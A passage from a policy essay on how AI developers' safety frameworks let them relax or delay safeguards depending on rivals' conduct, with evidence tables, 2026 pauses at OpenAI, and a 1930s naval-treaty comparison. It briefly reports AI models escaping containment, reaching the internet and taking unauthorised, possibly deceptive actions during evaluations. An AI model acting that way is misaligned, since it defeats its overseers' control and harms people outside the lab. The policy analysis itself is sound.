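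There is good reason to treat protections against theft differently from filters. A thief skilled enough to break into developer A could easily download an equally capable open model instead, regardless of how many users A has or whether those users have heard of the open model. The same reasoning doesn't justify dropping a filter, because many of the people a filter stops are less skilled and may have no practical alternative.

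The comparison covers only open models, whereas Google DeepMind's wording might also cover closed ones. Even for security, A would have to be careful in practice, because weaker protection for an old model could expose its newest one if it kept both on the same computers.

It is uncertain whether the Code lets a company drop a safety measure, such as a filter, because of an open-weight model. DeepSeek or Zhipu could therefore affect how well a European signatory has to guard an older model, but might not affect which requests it has to block.

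### The case for open release, and the objections

Open-weight models have benefits that closed models don't provide. According to AISI, users can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their needs and pay only for computing power. The developer can't change the model or take it away. This permanence, which makes a dangerous release so serious, is an advantage for anyone who builds a service on a harmless model. Some safety research, including AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

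OpenAI gives health care as an example. In its tests of realistic medical conversations, gpt-oss-120b did nearly as well as o3. A clinic with little money could run such a model on its own computer and keep its patients' data there, though OpenAI says the model can't replace a doctor.

But low cost helps attackers too. In AISI's simulated network, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for $85.

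Some open-weight developers also release models with few safeguards against misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. A determined attacker could still retrain a model that refused more often, but better refusals could stop someone who lacked the skill to do so.

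These benefits and dangers depend heavily on how capable the model is. AISI doesn't recommend a general ban. It thinks developers could reduce the risk by combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, although none guarantees safety. A developer could also hold back its weights until defenders had used an equally capable closed model for several months.

Open-weight developers could make a reciprocal commitment by promising to publish a dangerous model only if an equally capable one was already available to download. OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss was a looser version of this test, since it allowed a small advance. If every developer followed the strict version, the dangerous capabilities available to download would not increase. But if one developer ignored it, the others could publish models up to that developer's level.

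## Proving what a rival has done, and whether the clauses have been used

Before company A can relax its safety commitments because of another developer's release, it has to know what that developer has done. This is fairly easy with an open-weight model, because A can download it and test what it can do and how quickly its refusals can be removed. With a closed model, A sees only what customers see. With an unreleased model, which OpenAI's clause also covers, A may see nothing.

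### Three findings before a company relaxes

Williams and colleagues divide the judgement into three findings, and note that no framework explains how a company would reach them.

| What A must find | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The rival's model has passed the capability threshold | A overestimates the model |
| The rival's safeguards are weaker than A's | A underestimates the safeguards |
| Lowering A's safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk | A underestimates the increase |

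A model's capabilities can be hard to judge even for its developer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A competitor has much less information. If it relies on the rival's press releases and published test scores, it may compare results from different tests or believe an exaggerated claim.

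Safeguards are even harder to assess, because two companies can reach the same level of protection by different methods. One may train its model to refuse dangerous requests while another filters them before they reach the model, so a tester who looks only for a filter will underrate the company that relies on training. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work. Without such methods, a company can't rigorously measure a rival's safeguards either.

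To make the finding about total risk, A has to decide how large an increase would be "meaningful", then work out which safeguards it could lower and by how much. The answer depends on facts about other people, such as how many attackers would switch to the rival's model.

Each error in the table makes relaxing look safer than it is. If A errs in the other direction, it keeps a safeguard it could have dropped, which costs money and annoys some users but puts no one in danger. A's doubts about each finding also compound. If A is 80% sure of each finding and the findings are independent, it can be only 51% sure of all three. To be 90% sure of all three, it would need to be about 97% sure of each.

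Even with open weights to test, a company could be confident of only one of the three findings about Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the one about safeguards. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that SaferAI set. Its capability is less clear. It matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short hacking tasks but got only about a third of the way through the simulated network attack, and neither result settles whether it meets OpenAI's definition of High. The tests also leave total risk uncertain, because none of them measured how many attackers would use GLM-5.2 if OpenAI kept its filters and how many would give up.

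### When the evidence is missing

OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it can "rigorously confirm" what a rival has done, and Anthropic must match careful competitors only if it has "strong evidence" that all of them are careful. If they can't find out, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, but Anthropic has no duty to delay.

The table shows how the two rules treat S, a hypothetical secretive developer that will soon have a highly capable model. In this example, S passes every other test and all the other competitors are careful.

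| What is known about S | OpenAI's relaxation clause | Anthropic's duty to match |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence that S is careful | Safeguards stay | Anthropic must delay until it matches its competitors |
| No good evidence either way | Safeguards stay | No duty to delay |
| Strong evidence that S is careless | OpenAI may relax, on conditions | No duty to delay |

When it is unknown whether a rival is careful (the middle row), OpenAI's clause has the same result as for a careful rival (the top row), while Anthropic's duty has the same result as for a careless one (the bottom row).

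This can make Anthropic's duty hard to trigger. If four competitors are all careful and each has an independent 70% chance of being able to prove it, Anthropic gets strong evidence about all four only 24% of the time. In the other 76% of cases, the duty doesn't apply even though all four are careful.

The rules also give companies different reasons to investigate. A company with a relaxation clause gains by looking closely at S, because it might find a weakness that lets it save money. A company with a matching duty may prefer not to look, because proof that S was careful could force it to wait. Anthropic promises to use its best efforts to assess how careful its competitors are, but that promise takes effect only once the duty applies.

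A rival that wants Anthropic to be careful can help by proving that it is careful too. Anthropic writes that its commitments may help to avoid a race to the bottom if other developers invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety, as it intends to do. But S may have good reasons to keep its defences secret, since a detailed account of them would help thieves as well as competitors.

Reversing the default would remove Anthropic's incentive not to look for evidence. Anthropic would have to delay unless it had strong evidence that a competitor was careless. But a competitor could then work at full speed, publish nothing, and hold Anthropic back indefinitely, which is close to the damaging delay Karnofsky feared.

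### What outsiders can find out

How often either default matters depends on how much a company can learn about its rivals. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, an exercise that Williams and colleagues mention as a possible source of evidence. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than its own models to go along with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini. To allow the tests, both companies switched off some safeguards outside the models, such as filters on requests. The tests therefore provided much more evidence about the models than about the filters that a relaxation clause might remove.

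Government institutes have tested Chinese models without needing the developers' help. Evidence such as CAISI's jailbreak test of DeepSeek's R1-0528, described earlier, could support a claim of weaker safeguards. American models don't always do well in government tests either. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that AISI saw the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models take unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine cybersecurity evaluation, some of which may have been deceptive.

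Published policies are easier to compare, but they are weaker evidence. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice in each area would have scored 54%. These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with excellent safeguards and a vague policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A rival can't predict from such a policy what the company will do, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether the company kept its word.

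The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies in 2025 and found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (Zhipu's international name). Of the other five, only xAI had set numerical limits for the risks in its framework. xAI's models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A competitor could run MASK on xAI's models because researchers have published it, but can't repeat the biology and chemistry test, which is internal to xAI.

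More recent grades come from Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by two former OpenAI employees. It graded companies on six practices, including how they contain their models, monitor them and let outsiders check their work. According to Ámbito's *OpenAI, Meta y Google, bajo la lupa por sus medidas de seguridad*, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F. Google lost marks because it had not yet carried out its latest safety plans, while Guidelight found few concrete plans at xAI or Meta. On this evidence, a matching duty that covered these five companies would probably not apply, even if the class included no foreign developers.

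Embedded evaluators could see much more. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that outside organisations would check its models from the training stage onwards, rather than shortly before release, as they usually had. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *OpenAI安全評估提前到訓練階段 AI雙雄新模型降價搶客* that OpenAI was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, and that evaluators might do the most sensitive work inside its offices. Anthropic's arrangement is with Accenture.

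Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and who see a version with almost nothing removed. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments, including any disagreements, within 30 days. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports still depend largely on self-reporting, so a competitor could rely more safely on an outside review. But Anthropic has to commission a full public review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any other time, though that review may stay private.

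| Evidence | What it examines | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other | Public models, with some filters off | Every other developer |
| Government tests of Chinese models | Released models | Developers that the institutes have not tested, and all internal practices |
| Stelling and colleagues | Written policies | Developers without a framework, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu |
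| Future of Life Institute | Written policies | Moonshot, Xiaomi and Mistral, among others |
| Guidelight | Containment, monitoring and outside checks | All Chinese developers and Mistral |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal practices | Companies that have not invited them in |

The closest inspection covers the fewest companies, those that have already promised the most. For Chinese developers, most of the evidence concerns how released models behave. This may be enough to show that a developer's misuse safeguards are weak, but it could hardly show that the developer is careful enough to satisfy Anthropic's duty, which also depends on security and on whether the model has dangerous goals.

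### Whether anyone has used a relaxation clause

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced that it lowered a safeguard under a relaxation clause. Anthropic's clause was in force from October 2024 to February 2026, and OpenAI's dates from April 2025.

This silence is stronger evidence that the clauses haven't been used for some policies than for others. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes under its clause, so there should be a public record if it has used the clause. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could adopt weaker safeguards based on a comparison with other developers' models without announcing it.

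A company can also respond to its rivals by rewriting its policy. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause, partly because of how it expected rivals to behave. It had apparently never used the relaxation clause it had written for responding to rivals. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments when they revised their frameworks, and that without a record of what changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

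Anthropic was acting on a forecast. It still writes in the July 2026 version that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

### The pauses of 2026

A few weeks after that version took effect, OpenAI began to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The table lists the main interruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

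| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | Until each type of work met new security rules; many were still waiting on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The attack and Astra's abilities |
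| OpenAI, announced in August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 18 August | It wanted more evidence of alignment first |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | It needed more time to meet its own standards |
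| Anthropic, later in the year | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |

None of these decisions depended on a rival doing the same. In August, Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. At a staff meeting in September, he also discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui thought agreement might be hard to reach. Days later, Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing was not the same as stopping, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*.

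At least part of OpenAI's slowdown came from an ordinary if-then rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would hold back work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. That framework also contains the relaxation clause, but OpenAI did not mention competitors' safeguards in its explanation of 18 August.

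OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. 刘 reports that its revenue grew to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, and that Anthropic's revenue exceeded $11.5 billion that quarter. In the race experiment described earlier, participants who had fallen behind were the most likely to choose Unsafe. OpenAI was behind in revenue and paused anyway, but it had just had a serious public accident, which the experiment did not include.

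The pauses are weaker evidence about longer delays. OpenAI stopped some work for two weeks and some for 11 days, whereas Karnofsky worried about a pause that might last years. Altman still expected new models soon and said the August pause would affect only later ones. Other companies kept going, and PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI with Meta in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. One developer pausing while others move forward is part of what Anthropic feared, but nothing suggests that OpenAI lost its place at the frontier or that the pause made the world less safe.

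Outsiders could not check much of this. Commenters quoted by 刘 asked what evidence outsiders could see that OpenAI had really strengthened its systems. Some suspected marketing, and one wondered whether labs would start citing safety when a training run had simply gone badly. OpenAI later released more detail. According to Business Today, its monitoring system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The length of the halt that followed comes from OpenAI's own November post, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

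A competitor with a matching duty would find it hard to classify OpenAI from this record. The company stopped work, at some loss to itself, when something went wrong, which suggests that it is careful. But it had to stop because a model had got past its defences, two months after a much worse escape.

### A naval treaty with the same problem

Governments faced a similar question about a secretive rival in the 1930s, and their answer is much better documented. The Second London Naval Treaty, which Britain, the United States and France signed in March 1936, limited the size and guns of warships. Japan had walked out of the negotiations in January, and Italy had refused to sign. The treaty therefore needed rules for what its members could do if countries outside it built bigger ships.

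The London naval treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to a calibre (barrel width) of 14 inches. But if any of the five powers that had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 (Britain, the United States, France, Italy and Japan) failed to accept that limit by 1 April 1937, the maximum would rise to 16 inches for everyone. Japan refused, and the limit rose. The United States then chose 16-inch guns for its new battleships, while Britain kept the 14-inch guns it had already ordered.

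This relaxation clause listed the five countries whose refusal would count, required only one refusal, and set a date as the deadline. No one had to investigate anything, because a country either accepted the limit or did not. The clause also fixed how far the standard could fall, since one holdout moved the limit by only two inches.

Under a separate provision, if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a warship that exceeded the treaty's limits, a member could exceed them too, as far as its security required. It first had to tell the other members what it planned and why. They would then consult to keep the departure as small as possible, and the member could normally go ahead after three months.

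By early 1938, there were persistent reports that Japan was building battleships above the 35,000-ton limit, but Britain, the United States and France could not confirm them. On 5 February, they asked Japan for an assurance that it was keeping within the limits, and warned that without one by 20 February, they would have to assume it was exceeding them. Japan refused to disclose its plans. The three governments invoked the provision and agreed in June to raise the limit to 45,000 tons, leaving the maximum gun calibre at 16 inches.

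Their rule for missing evidence differed from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They put a direct question to the rival, set a deadline and treated a refusal as an admission. In this case they were right, and the truth was worse than they had assumed. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with guns of just over 18 inches, in November 1937.

Not all the members went as far as the new limit allowed. Britain said it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being. France said it would stay at 35,000 as long as no other continental European power went higher. France in effect chose a narrower reference class than its partners, since the ships that most threatened it were German and Italian.

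An AI company could copy the procedure by asking S about its safeguards and setting a date for the answer, but it would learn less from silence. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be following the rules or breaking them, and that rule-breakers refuse to answer 90% of the time. If navies that follow the rules refuse only 20% of the time, a refusal raises the chance that a navy is breaking them from 50% to 82%. If careful AI labs refuse 70% of the time, because they have trade secrets and defences to protect, a refusal raises the chance that a lab is careless only to 56%. A relaxation clause that treated silence as proof would then often let a company drop its safeguards when its rival was careful.

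Battleships were also much easier to track than safeguards. They took years to build in a few large shipyards, so a government that misjudged a rival's plans had time to correct its own. A developer can remove a filter in an afternoon, and its rivals may never learn what its internal monitoring looks like.

The most important difference is what each side gains by relaxing its limits. Bigger guns can help a navy defend itself against an enemy that has them, but a company that drops its filter because a rival has none gets no protection from the rival's model, and the extra danger falls mostly on customers and strangers. The comparison works better for a promise to delay, since a company that waits while a rival pushes ahead may lose its position much as a navy would. Even in that case, the three governments gave notice, stated their reasons and consulted one another before they built larger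 ships, whereas Anthropic can end a delay once it no longer believes that its lead is significant.
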